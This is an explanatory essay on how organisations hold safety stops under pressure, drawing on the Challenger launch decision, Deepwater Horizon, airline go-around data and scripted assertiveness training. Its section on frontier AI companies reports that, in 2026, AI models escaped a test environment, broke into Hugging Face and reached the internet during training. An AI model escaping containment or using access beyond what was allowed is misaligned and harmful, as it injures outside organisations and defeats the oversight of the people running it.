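# How organisations keep to a safety stop under pressure from management, the law or the state

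## What a safety stop is and how pressure reverses one

A safety stop is a decision to halt, refuse or withhold work because someone judges it too dangerous to continue. Examples include a pilot breaking off a landing, a surgeon postponing an operation and a company keeping a finished product off the market. Such decisions are often short-lived. Whoever stops the work faces immediate delays, expense and irritated colleagues, but cannot point to the accident that the stop may have prevented, because it never happened. Superiors, customers, courts and governments can all have reasons to want the work to resume.

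A safety stop has four steps, and pressure affects each differently. First, someone has to notice the trigger, a condition agreed beforehand that should set off a stop, such as reaching a temperature limit or failing a test. Second, someone has to call the stop by telling the right person plainly that the work must halt. Some firms have a stop-work authority, a policy that lets anyone halt a job they believe is unsafe. Elsewhere the power belongs to one official, or nobody has settled who holds it. Third, people have to hold the stop, which means keeping it in force until the work meets the conditions for restarting. The fourth step is the restart decision, in which a person with authority decides, on some evidence, that the work may resume. People who give in to pressure and end a stop are also making a restart decision, though they seldom call it that.

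Management pressure comes from superiors and owners, legal pressure from courts, contracts and lawsuits, and state pressure from governments, through orders, threats or the loss of government business. Before anyone has spoken up, all three mostly come as a deadline. A hurried team does not look for the trigger, or sees it but has no time to work out what it means. A penalty clause, or a budget that a legislature has tied to output, can rush a team without anyone giving an order.

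When someone calls the stop, the pressure becomes personal, because the objector may expect retaliation, meaning punishment for refusing or reporting, which ranges from exclusion through dismissal to prosecution. A confidentiality agreement or a secrecy law can also put the objector's savings or liberty at risk. Once the stop is in force, managers can shift the burden of proof from supporters, who had to show that the work was safe, to objectors, who must now show that it is dangerous. They can also isolate an objector by moving the discussion to a meeting that he or she is not part of. A customer can sue for its mounting losses, and a government can hint that it will award its next contract elsewhere. When the restart is being decided, superiors can overrule or replace anyone still holding out, and a court or government can issue a legally binding order that makes further refusal an offence.

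### The Challenger teleconference

One of the best-documented reversals happened the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints against hot gas. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, later reconstructed the evening almost hour by hour.

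On 27 January NASA called off a launch because of crosswinds and reset it for 9:38 the next morning, when forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C). On the afternoon of the 27th, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, gathered his colleagues, who were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, compared a cold O-ring to a brick and a warm one to a sponge, because a hard ring moves more slowly into the gap it has to close. He was confident in the second ring behind it only for roughly the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. On the coldest flight so far, in January 1985, with the rings at 53°F (12°C), gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and left grease "jet black". NASA's launch commit criteria, its conditions for proceeding with a countdown, set no limit for joint temperature, so no trigger covered cold joints. NASA had placed a special constraint on launches in July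 1985 because of seal damage, but Lawrence Mulloy, its booster project manager, had waived it six times in a row.

Thiokol still called the stop. On a teleconference between Utah and NASA centres in Alabama and Florida that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him when NASA asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, told the Commission that he had worked with Hardy for 25 years and believed him. This testimony suggests that the stop would have held if Thiokol had repeated its recommendation.

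But Hardy had also said that the recommendation appalled him. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He recalled saying that the shuttle might not fly until April under such a limit, though he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him. Listeners pressed Boisjoly to quantify his concern, but he could not, and someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight launched at 75°F. Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data because NASA found the recommendation unacceptable. Mulloy denied this and testified that going off the line was Thiokol's own idea.

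The caucus lasted half an hour. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president present, opened it by saying that a management decision was necessary. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, took a sketch and photographs to the managers' end of the table, but gave up when they could not persuade them. In his account, published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly remembers "cold stares" and Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody polled them.

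Lund explained in his testimony why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, he said, but that evening the roles switched without his noticing: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." His engineers could not prove this. Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that no such proof could have existed, since five of the seals held even on the day of the launch. Cold made failure more likely, but evidence of a higher risk cannot justify a stop when the rules require certainty.

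At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out the decision to go ahead with the launch. He said that the temperature data were inconclusive, that the first O-ring could withstand three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second would seal if the first did not. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. At the launch site, McDonald kept arguing and said that he would not want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry, but NASA's managers told him it was not his concern. Later that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned the shuttle programme's manager about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, who did not know of the dispute either, testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. at a temperature of 36°F (2°C), according to Columbia Magazine's *How the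 Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and disintegrated 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew members.

A second contractor, Rockwell, also had misgivings that morning but never clearly recommended against launching. Its concern was ice on parts of the launch tower, which played no part in the accident. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch, but they told the meeting that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. NASA's officials took this as a reservation. The Commission also found the recommendation ambiguous, although it criticised NASA for again seeming to want proof of danger.

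### Coercion or habit

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. On that reading, the pressure came from both the state and management. A government agency pressed a company that depended on it for business, and a senior manager pressed his vice president.

In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) recalls that she began with much the same view but abandoned it as she read NASA's archived documents. Actions that the Commission had taken for rule violations turned out to comply with the rules. A waiver, for instance, was a signed record that engineers had carried out an extra review. She calls her explanation the normalisation of deviance. A group repeatedly sees signs that something is wrong, finds a respectable reason to accept each one, and ends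 up treating as normal what would once have alarmed it. This cycle ran for years with the boosters. Engineers found a damaged O-ring, flagged it as a possible danger, analysed it, and declared the risk acceptable. After the next flight returned safely, they used the damage they had accepted as the standard for judging the next case. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of those analyses. The habit had political causes, since the White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget and made efficiency the measure of its success.

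Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* traces the same habits through the teleconference. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before costly preparations began at midnight. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors that undercut their argument. Thiokol muted its line during the caucus, so people in Alabama and Florida did not learn that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those two sites expected the launch to be called off. Nobody thought to plot temperature against seal damage for every flight. Two of the Commission's investigators, neither of them an engineer, did this after the accident and found a clear link.

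She also found that, of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. That weakens the claim that engineers were united against managers. NASA's record with other stops weakens it too, since the same booster engineers had earlier won a two-month delay and Challenger's own launch had already been postponed three times.

Boisjoly read Vaughan's manuscript and protested, "You make us sound like puppets." Allinson's *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of her book, likewise attacked her for reducing the launch to administrators routinely following procedure. The objection has some force for the caucus, where one named man pressed another to change his answer and the objectors had no vote. Habit better explains why no trigger existed and why the case for stopping was so poorly prepared. It also limited what courage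 could have achieved. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting further damage to the boosters but no catastrophe, and the one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call. Protection from retaliation might have kept Boisjoly talking, but it would not have given the others a reason to join him.

### When the stop itself is mistaken

NASA's managers had technical reasons to object and were not simply bullying. The leak at 75°F counted against the theory that cold caused the damage, and Mulloy could cite two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test device rather than an actual joint. The 53°F limit was the lowest temperature engineers had experience with, not a known point of failure, and McDonald could see why NASA disputed it. A stop that nobody may question could keep experimental vehicles grounded indefinitely,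 and people who have sat through a few needless stops will take the next one less seriously. Organisations need to be able to lift a stop when the evidence supports it, without giving way to pressure alone.

The Challenger record gives some idea of how to tell evidence from pressure. A test result bears on whether the seal will hold, while a launch date in April and a customer's dismay do not. Mason testified that the caucus brought out a point the earlier discussion had missed, that O-rings had still sealed in tests with large pieces cut out of them. That was evidence, and the engineers should have had the chance to answer it before the managers acted on it. Boisjoly, in his account at the Online Ethics Center, maintains that management never carried out the re-evaluation it had asked for, and that seven of the nine statements on its final chart were reasons against launching. Vaughan argues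 that people who want to launch should have to produce hard numbers, but that in unprecedented conditions the observations and intuitions of those closest to the hardware should be enough to hold a launch back.

### Stops at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They can make a safety stop by pausing a training run, withholding a finished model, or refusing a customer a particular use. OpenAI did the first two in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: in July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and preliminary evidence suggested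 that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI paused training again in September, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also lists withholding a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, among the company's measures.

Safety stops in AI differ from those in a factory or on a launch pad. People in AI disagree about whether the worst dangers exist at all, whereas everyone at Thiokol agreed on what a failed seal would do and argued about the odds, and an AI company may have to act on preliminary signs. The harm also falls mostly on outsiders. A worker who halts an unsafe lift protects himself and his crew, but the organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into had no say in its training runs. Rivals also carry on during a pause, so a manager can argue that stopping will hand the lead to a less careful competitor. That is a legitimate point about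 whether stopping does any good, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe, and a manager can make it against any stop, whatever the evidence.

The September pause also shows how important the restart decision can be. OpenAI had stopped after a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, after setting teams of AI agents to attack its own systems and repairing the weaknesses they found, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company also barred internet access during training until it considers its safeguards adequate. OpenAI therefore had evidence for restarting of a kind that Thiokol's managers did not have. But it called the stop, set the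 conditions and judged for itself that it had met them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that, in the week OpenAI announced the restart, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

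## Written stop rules and why people do not use them

No rule covered cold O-rings in January 1986, so Thiokol's engineers had to propose a limit and defend it on the same evening. Organisations can avoid this by writing the rule beforehand. They can give their people a general authority to stop whatever they judge unsafe, or they can set a measurable limit and require a stop whenever the work crosses it. Airlines have used measurable limits for decades, but their flight data show that almost all crews who cross one carry on.

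### A permission and a limit

A stop-work authority procedure typically has six steps. Suppose a worker sees a crane about to swing a load over a path where people are walking. The worker stops the job by shouting or signalling, then notifies the supervisor. The supervisor and the crew assess the danger together. If they agree it is real, they correct it, perhaps by closing the path, and the supervisor restarts the lift once everyone knows about the change. Later somebody follows up by recording the stop and telling other crews what went wrong. The worker controls only the first two steps. From the assessment onwards, other people take part in the decisions, and they can ask for proof of danger, as NASA's managers did with Thiokol. Some firms also have workers sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae point out in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021)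 that this turns the permission into a duty.

A numerical trigger removes the need to assess the danger. If the rule forbids lifting in winds above a stated speed, anyone who can read the gauge knows that the lift must stop, and nobody has to win an argument about it. But such a rule covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. A general authority to stop work applies to any danger, but only works if somebody recognises the danger and is willing to say so.

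The Deepwater Horizon disaster shows that permission to stop work is not enough if people do not recognise the danger. On 20 April 2010 the crew of the drilling rig, which BP had hired from Transocean, lost control of a well in the Gulf of Mexico, and the blowout killed 11 people. Both companies had stop-work authority policies, so the people on the rig had permission to stop. Earlier that evening the crew had tested the seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure and watching whether it rose again. In the drill pipe it rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that the seal was leaking. But a second line into the well showed no flow, and the crew decided that the pressure had another cause. Several bodies, including the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, concluded that the crew had misread the test. Neither the companies nor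 the regulator had written down how to interpret it.

### What airline crews do at the limit

An approach is unstable if, at a set height before landing, the aircraft is too fast, too high, off its path or not yet set up to land. The prescribed response is a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, add power, climb away and usually try again. According to *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), a report from the airlines' trade association, IATA, operators check the approach at a series of "gates". If the speed, rate of descent, engine power, flight path or configuration does not meet set criteria at any gate, the go-around is mandatory. Common guidance puts the gate at 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather.

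About 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews abandon only about 3% of those and land the rest, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). These figures come from Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a study commissioned by the Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation. Organisations that tracked their own rates told the project, off the record, that compliance had stayed at 3 to 5% for a long time.

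Most of the 388 land without incident, which is a large part of why pilots do not follow the rule. The case for following it comes from accidents. Blajev and Curtis estimate that going around could prevent about half of all airline accidents. Roughly 65% of accidents happen during approach and landing, and they use an estimate that a go-around would have averted more than 80% of those. They concede that the underlying studies are somewhat subjective. The calculation also leaves out how many extra go-arounds it would take to prevent one accident.

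Go-arounds carry their own risks. Crews told the project that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, the 12 go-arounds in the example would produce about one such outcome, and full compliance would produce 40. Exceeding a limit is far less serious than a crash, but pilots have some reason to doubt that every unstable approach calls for a go-around.

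Later American figures are almost the same. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team Final Report* (2022) combined flight data with pilots' and controllers' reports from 2015 to 2018. It found that 97% of approaches were stable, and that crews abandoned 3% of the unstable ones and 16% of those the team classed as egregious. Crews evidently respond to the size of the deviation, but they still landed from about five out of six egregious approaches.

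### Why crews land anyway

To find out why, the Foundation turned to the Presage Group, a consultancy that studies behaviour at work. Smith, Jamieson and Curtis describe the survey in *Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (2013). A total of 2,340 airline pilots around the world completed it anonymously between February and September 2012. Each recalled in detail the minutes before deciding either to go around or to land from an unstable approach. About half had done both in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one or the other, to guard against the possibility that cautious pilots have different memories from bold ones.

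The table gives average answers from the randomly assigned pilots, as Blajev and Curtis report them. Higher numbers mean stronger agreement or influence.

| Measure | Recalled a go-around | Recalled landing |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Agreed with the company's go-around policy (1–6) | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
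| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Influence of pressure from peers and the profession (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was right (1–6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Pilots who landed and pilots who went around differed most, by far, in how dangerous the approach seemed before they decided. Pressure from colleagues mattered a little, and company pressure hardly at all. Smith and colleagues report that pilots who landed had expected less support from their employers, but that finding depends on including pilots who had done only one of the two. Among the randomly assigned pilots, the difference is too small to be statistically reliable. Both groups thought the company would support them if they went around.

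Pilots also recalled landing from unstable approaches more often in clear weather, when they could see the runway from miles away. Someone had prompted the crew to go around in 56% of the go-around accounts, compared with 13% of the landing accounts. Pilots who landed were more likely to say that the cockpit hierarchy had inhibited them and that they worried about losing face. Airlines have tried to address these problems through assertiveness training.

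Many pilots later regretted landing, although most described the touchdown as normal. Their companies mostly neither criticised nor supported them. Smith and colleagues see this as an example of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, since each uneventful landing seems to confirm that a skilled crew can manage the risk. A crew can pass a gate without giving a reason, whereas NASA's engineers at least had to record why they accepted the O-ring damage.

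The study's main weakness is that it relies on pilots' memories. Pilots have good reason to remember an approach as threatening if they went around and as manageable if they landed safely. Random assignment determined which event each pilot described, but not which decision the pilot had made at the time. Presage also scored the answers on its own nine-part model of "situational awareness", so its conclusion that pilots who landed were less aware on all nine counts partly restates that they saw less danger.

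*Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (Smith, Jameson and Curtis, 2013) reports a second experiment, in which 1,754 of the pilots said when they would abandon a hypothetical approach, so their answers did not rely on memory. At 1,000 feet, more than 80% saw no need to go around when the aircraft was flying 10 knots faster than its reference landing speed, and more than half still saw none at 500 feet. They were stricter about the flight path. Between 30 and 40% would tolerate a deviation beyond the published limit at 1,000 feet, but only 10% would at 500 feet. Many crews who break the rule at 1,000 feet therefore seem to be following a rule of their own that takes effect at a lower height.

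### When the trigger is unclear

Airline limits leave room for argument even when they are stated as numbers. IATA notes that the height at which an approach must be stable varies between operators, types of approach and weather conditions, and warns that this can cause confusion. The Foundation's own older guidance required an ordinary approach to be stable by 500 feet at the latest in clear weather, but allowed a pilot circling to line up with a runway to keep turning until 300 feet. Blajev and Curtis remark that a pilot could easily conclude that 300 feet was safe for an ordinary approach too.

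Airlines also weaken the rule by how they monitor it. Most policies require a go-around when a single measurement is out of limits, but many flight-data programmes report an approach only when at least two are, and some treat anything short of three as a low-level alert. Management may therefore never learn that a pilot broke the rule by landing slightly too fast. Blajev and Curtis ask why crews should worry about approaches that their managers have chosen not to track.

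Few managers seemed to know how often crews broke the rule. In a companion survey of 128 airline managers, those willing to guess put average compliance at 20% across the industry and 34% at their own company. Those who cited their company's flight data gave an average of 44%. Nobody checked these answers, so some may have been right, and too few managers completed the survey for it to represent the profession. But the 14 managers whose data showed compliance below 10% were more worried than the rest. Across the whole sample, the managers who saw the greatest risk more often said that they could only make recommendations. Curtis told Premium on Safety (2020) that pilots "made their own decisions because they knew there was little oversight from management".

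When crews check the trigger also matters. In a 16-year study of landings in which the aircraft ran off the runway, just over half had followed a stable approach and gone wrong only during the landing itself. Pilots can still go around until they deploy reverse thrust, but most airlines' standard calls come earlier, at the approach gate, and a pilot who answers the check by calling "landing" in effect treats the decision as final.

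Blajev and Curtis also distinguish calls that a colleague makes only when something is wrong from calls that are required every time. If a call is required only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well, that the colleague missed the problem, or that they did not dare to mention the captain's error. A compulsory call removes that doubt. It also means a junior pilot does not have to decide whether to speak, since everyone expects to hear the reading.

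### Whether airlines can raise compliance

A couple of airlines told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance was close to 100%, but the report does not name them or explain how they achieved it. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found large differences between American carriers and called for research into whether training, culture or something else explained them. These differences suggest that 3% is not what pilots will always do, although no one has shown which company practices make the difference.

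Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts that tell the crew an approach is unstable, and think these could be the most effective measure. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They propose no longer requiring go-arounds for approaches that carry very little risk. In their example, an aircraft must touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. Before descending, the crew would agree that this limit was absolute if the runway was short and slippery. If it was long and dry, they could agree to extend the limit to ten seconds, within bounds set by the company.

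An exception on those terms differs from NASA's repeated waivers for the booster seals, because the crew sets it before the pressure starts and cannot widen it during the descent. It could still become normal practice if every crew learned to brief the longer limit. Smith and colleagues add that lowering the gate without making crews more alert might increase the risk.

Presage's claims of success call for caution because the firm sells go-around programmes to airlines, and Curtis, who co-chaired the Foundation's project, worked for it. The Presage Group's *Aviation Client Case Study* (2025) describes a programme that the firm began with Virgin Australia in 2024. It includes warm praise from one of the airline's training captains and lists findings such as "crews supported in decisions", but it gives no compliance rate from before or after the programme began.

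### Handing the job to someone else

Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, held ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry, whose employers often give them a written "Authority to Stop an Unsafe Task". They concluded that stopping depends on more than a worker's willingness, and that the authority needs support from the conditions around it, from procedures to relations with colleagues. According to the summary by Havinga and colleagues, workers mentioned fear of how others would react, disagreement about the risk, doubts about their own credibility and worries over job security. Some found a written policy helpful because they could point to it as their reason for stopping. These findings rest on workers' own accounts, however, and participants may remember the dramatic occasions best.

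Havinga and his colleagues watched the work instead. During a three-month study of a water utility, Havinga rode along with six repair crews, ten operators in all, as they dealt with burst mains and leaks. He counted a job as a stop if the crew left it unfinished at the assigned time or considered doing so. By this broad definition, more than half of the days he observed included at least one stop. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

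Operators passed on a job if it needed a bigger crew or different tools, if it would outlast the shift, or if the repair would cut off customers' water around dinner time. The crew told the dispatchers what the job needed, and the dispatchers sent someone else. Nobody asked the crew to justify the decision, and new operators swapped rules of thumb about which jobs to pass on. The operators saw this as working out how best to get the job done, not as a safety decision.

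Written procedures rarely decided whether crews stopped work. Before hazardous tasks, crews had to complete a checklist, and they were supposed to cancel the work or get special permission if they could not meet a requirement. All but one of the crews said that at least one item that day was impossible. Some ticked it anyway, others left it blank or put a cross beside it, and all did the work in much the same way. They reasoned that stopping would achieve nothing because the next crew would have the same tools and face the same impossible item.

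Havinga saw only one stop that a checklist had influenced. An operator found that a leak was inside a railway corridor, where the rules required a rail observer, and he phoned to ask for one without opening the checklist. He already knew the requirement, and the utility could meet it. Stopping for this item, unlike the ignored ones, led to a safer way of doing the job.

Havinga and colleagues conclude that organisations should make stopping a normal part of work, by writing alternative methods into procedures or keeping specialist teams that crews can hand a job to. They doubt that workers need special training or policies to encourage them to stop. Their evidence comes from one utility, which is too little to support that doubt. Operators there already trusted that people would listen to them, and had seen colleagues stop because of fatigue without being punished. A firm without that trust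 might still need such a policy.

### When nobody else can finish the job

The study suggests that stopping was easiest early in a job and when another crew could take over. If a job was urgent and no replacement crew was free, the crew carried on after talking to the dispatchers. Crews were also reluctant to leave once they had dug a hole, since they would have to fill it in or leave a danger to the public.

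In many serious stops, people cannot expect a better-equipped team to take over or the work to resume soon. Thiokol had no better-equipped contractor to take over the launch, and Mulloy took its temperature limit to mean a delay until April. An AI company that withholds a model under a written threshold may not know of any way to make it safe. In such cases people cannot tell themselves that stopping is just a better way to finish, because the work may not get finished. The title of Weber and colleagues' paper quotes a worker describing this difficulty.

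Having an alternative is not enough either. A crew on an unstable approach can nearly always fly round and try again, using some fuel and a few minutes. Crews still land about 97% of the time because they do not see enough danger to make going round worthwhile. The studies suggest that people stop readily when they both see a problem and have a workable alternative. An organisation can arrange some alternatives in advance, for example by keeping a spare launch date or agreeing with customers what they will get during a delay. Where it can offer none, the example of the water utility gives little reason to expect that people will stop easily, and those who call a stop will need other support.

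### Cover or blame

Researchers disagree about what a written stop rule does for the person who has to use it. Some think it helps workers who are under pressure to hurry, because they can justify stopping by pointing to the level of risk the organisation accepts rather than to their own unease. In focus groups by Weber and colleagues, some workers cited a policy as their reason for stopping, which supports this view.

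The opposing view is that the rule mainly protects the organisation. Havinga and colleagues observe that stop-work policies often oblige workers to stop unsafe work, which gives the organisation a way to hold them accountable if an accident follows. A manager who has collected signed pledges can say that anyone on site could have prevented the accident. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout, federal prosecutors charged the two BP supervisors who had overseen the pressure test with manslaughter. They later dropped those charges, and one man pleaded guilty to a pollution offence while a jury acquitted the other. The case concerned negligence rather than a stop-work pledge, but it shows that people close to the work can be blamed even when, as here, nobody had told them what a failed test looked like.

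A written stop rule can protect people who follow it and later be used to blame those who did not. Pilots expected support if they went around, and only 3 to 7% said their companies reprimanded anyone for doing so. Of those who described landing from an unstable approach, fewer than half said their companies reprimanded pilots for it. Breaking the rule therefore had few consequences for pilots who landed safely, but the rule could still be cited against a crew that crashed.

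A company can narrow that gap by treating a breach the same way whatever its outcome. If managers discuss all 388 unstable landings with the crews, pilots learn that the company takes the limit seriously, and managers learn which limits make no sense. Workers also need to see that people aren't punished for stops that turn out to have been unnecessary. At the water utility, operators knew of colleagues who had stopped and gone unpunished, and this seems to have influenced them more than the "zero harm" slogan, which one operator dismissed as "just a thing that people say".

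## Practising refusal with scripts, simulations and drills

A worker who notices a danger still has to say so, often to someone senior and with little time to think. Before the Challenger launch, Rockwell's managers in Florida passed on their company's warning so vaguely that NASA took it for a mere reservation. Wording agreed beforehand might have prevented this. Trainers in aviation, medicine and business therefore have people practise objecting before they need to. Protest movements similarly use role-play to prepare for arrest.

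### Settling the next move in advance

Even mild stress makes people worse at speaking up. PSQH's *Incivility in Operating Rooms Associated with Diminished Clinical Performance* describes a simulation study of trainee anaesthetists at three American medical institutions. When the surgeon was impatient, or addressed people by their job instead of their name, the trainees communicated less well and did worse at the medical work. A trainee who has already decided how to word an objection has less to work out while the surgeon is waiting. In rehearsal, trainees can also decide what to do if the surgeon says no, which they may not have considered if they prepared only their opening objection.

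Psychologists have studied a simple form of this preparation, the if-then plan, which they call an implementation intention. It turns a goal such as "I want to speak up about danger" into a plan such as "If the pressure in the pipe rises again after we have bled it off, then I will tell the supervisor to stop the job". Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that the plan ties a specific cue to a specific response. When the cue appears, the person does not have to decide again whether this is the moment to act.

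Without such help, people often fail to act on good intentions. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation Intentions*, cites a review of 422 studies with 82,107 participants, in which people's intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in their behaviour. But that figure may overstate the effect of intentions, since people tend to intend what they already do. In 47 experiments that changed people's intentions, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. A paper also titled *Implementation Intentions*, on the US National Cancer Institute's website, puts the effect at about 3% of the variation and adds that people act on their good intentions only 53% of the time.

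In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants and found that people who made if-then plans did better at reaching their goals than those who didn't, by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. If the results in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen planner would beat a randomly chosen non-planner about 68% of the time. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting One's Mind on Action*, gives 0.61 for the same analysis, which lowers the 68% to 67%. Publication bias is a bigger worry than this discrepancy, because researchers are less likely to publish experiments that find nothing, so pooled results in psychology are often too high.

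The tests covered academic, health and personal goals, such as finishing a piece of writing. Few bosses oppose such goals, so the results show that a plan can help people do what they already want to do, but not that it will help them defy a superior.

The go-around rule shows another limit of if-then plans. The rule already has that form, yet crews seldom obey it, largely because they see little danger in the approach they are flying. A plan would probably do little for a pilot who accepts the rule in general but doubts that this approach calls for it. It would be more useful to someone like Roger Boisjoly, who was sure of the danger but ran out of things to say.

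If-then plans can also set out what to say in reply. Thiokol's Robert Lund did not notice during the teleconference that NASA had reversed the burden of proof. He could have gone in with a plan such as "If anyone asks us to prove that the seals will fail, then I will ask them to prove that the seals will hold". He would still have had to recognise the request, which came as questions about data. People learn to recognise such requests more easily by hearing several versions in practice sessions than by reading a rule.

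### From a question to a stop

Airlines began to teach junior crew to object after accidents in which someone in the cockpit had known of the problem. In December 1978 a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing gear fault, and ten people died. The other two crew members had mentioned the fuel but hadn't pressed the point. US investigators concluded that the two had either not grasped how serious the problem was or not got their concern across, and recommended assertiveness training for junior crew. The courses that followed, which became known as crew resource management, teach crews to use everyone's knowledge, share out the work and question one another's decisions, usually through classroom teaching and simulator flights followed by a discussion. According to Havinga and colleagues, the early courses strongly emphasised assertiveness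 and treated it as an individual attitude or skill.

Graded assertiveness gives a junior pilot a series of increasingly forceful statements to use with the captain. Pilots often learn it as PACE, for probe, alert, challenge and emergency. The junior first asks a question to find out whether the captain has seen the problem, then states the problem, then says that the present plan is unsuitable, and finally warns of immediate danger and acts. Starting with a question spares the captain embarrassment if there is a good answer. But going through every step takes time, so a junior who sees the ground coming up should go straight to the last one.

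Under the two-challenge rule, a pilot who gets no adequate response after two challenges takes control, on the assumption that the other pilot is incapacitated. In the gentler version used in hospitals, anyone who sees a danger must raise it at least twice, and the person challenged must acknowledge it. If the answer is still not acceptable, the objector takes stronger action or goes to a supervisor. Because the rule makes persistence a duty, a nurse who repeats an objection need not look stubborn.

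TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork course that the US Defense Department and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed for hospitals, also teaches set phrases for raising a concern. The speaker says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "This is a safety issue". Rockwell's managers and NASA had no shared phrases like these, but everyone on a TeamSTEPPS team learns the same three, so a surgeon who hears the third should know that the speaker is no longer making a suggestion.

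Suppose a surgeon orders a form of penicillin, and the trainee who has to inject it sees an allergy warning on the patient's wristband. "Did you know he's allergic to penicillin?" she asks. The surgeon is running late and says that most people who think they're allergic to it are wrong. "I'm concerned," she says. "This is a penicillin, and his notes say he stopped breathing last time." The surgeon tells her to get on with it. "I'm uncomfortable giving him this. Can we use something else?" The surgeon says there isn't time. "This is a safety issue. Stop. I'm not giving it, and I'm calling Dr Shah." Dr Shah is the senior anaesthetist on duty.

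By the end of the script, the trainee has offered the surgeon a fact and an alternative, and has said exactly what she will not do and who will hear about it next. Because she holds the syringe, her refusal takes effect at once. An engineer who objects to a launch, or a researcher who objects to a training run, usually has no such control, so the last line of their script has to name someone who can halt the work. They need to know beforehand who that is.

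The opening question matters because the junior may be missing something. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation ran a role-play about a less clear case. The surgeon had ordered the antibiotic cefazolin, and the anaesthetist had learned that the patient once reacted to penicillin. But the patient had received two doses of cefazolin during that hospital stay without harm. Each player's instructions included information that the other player did not have. An exercise like this lets people practise finding out what the other side knows, as well as maintaining an objection. After about five minutes, the organiser had some difficulty stopping the players to discuss how they had tried to reach agreement.

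Giving Voice to Values, a teaching method that Mary Gentile developed for business schools, prepares people for conflicts that last longer than an operation. Students start with a person who has already decided what is right and work out how that person could get it done, instead of debating the decision as they would in a conventional ethics class. They identify who has to be persuaded and what each person stands to lose. They list the excuses they expect to hear, such as that everyone does it, that nobody will be hurt or that it is someone else's job. Then they write replies, say them aloud and revise them with help from other students.

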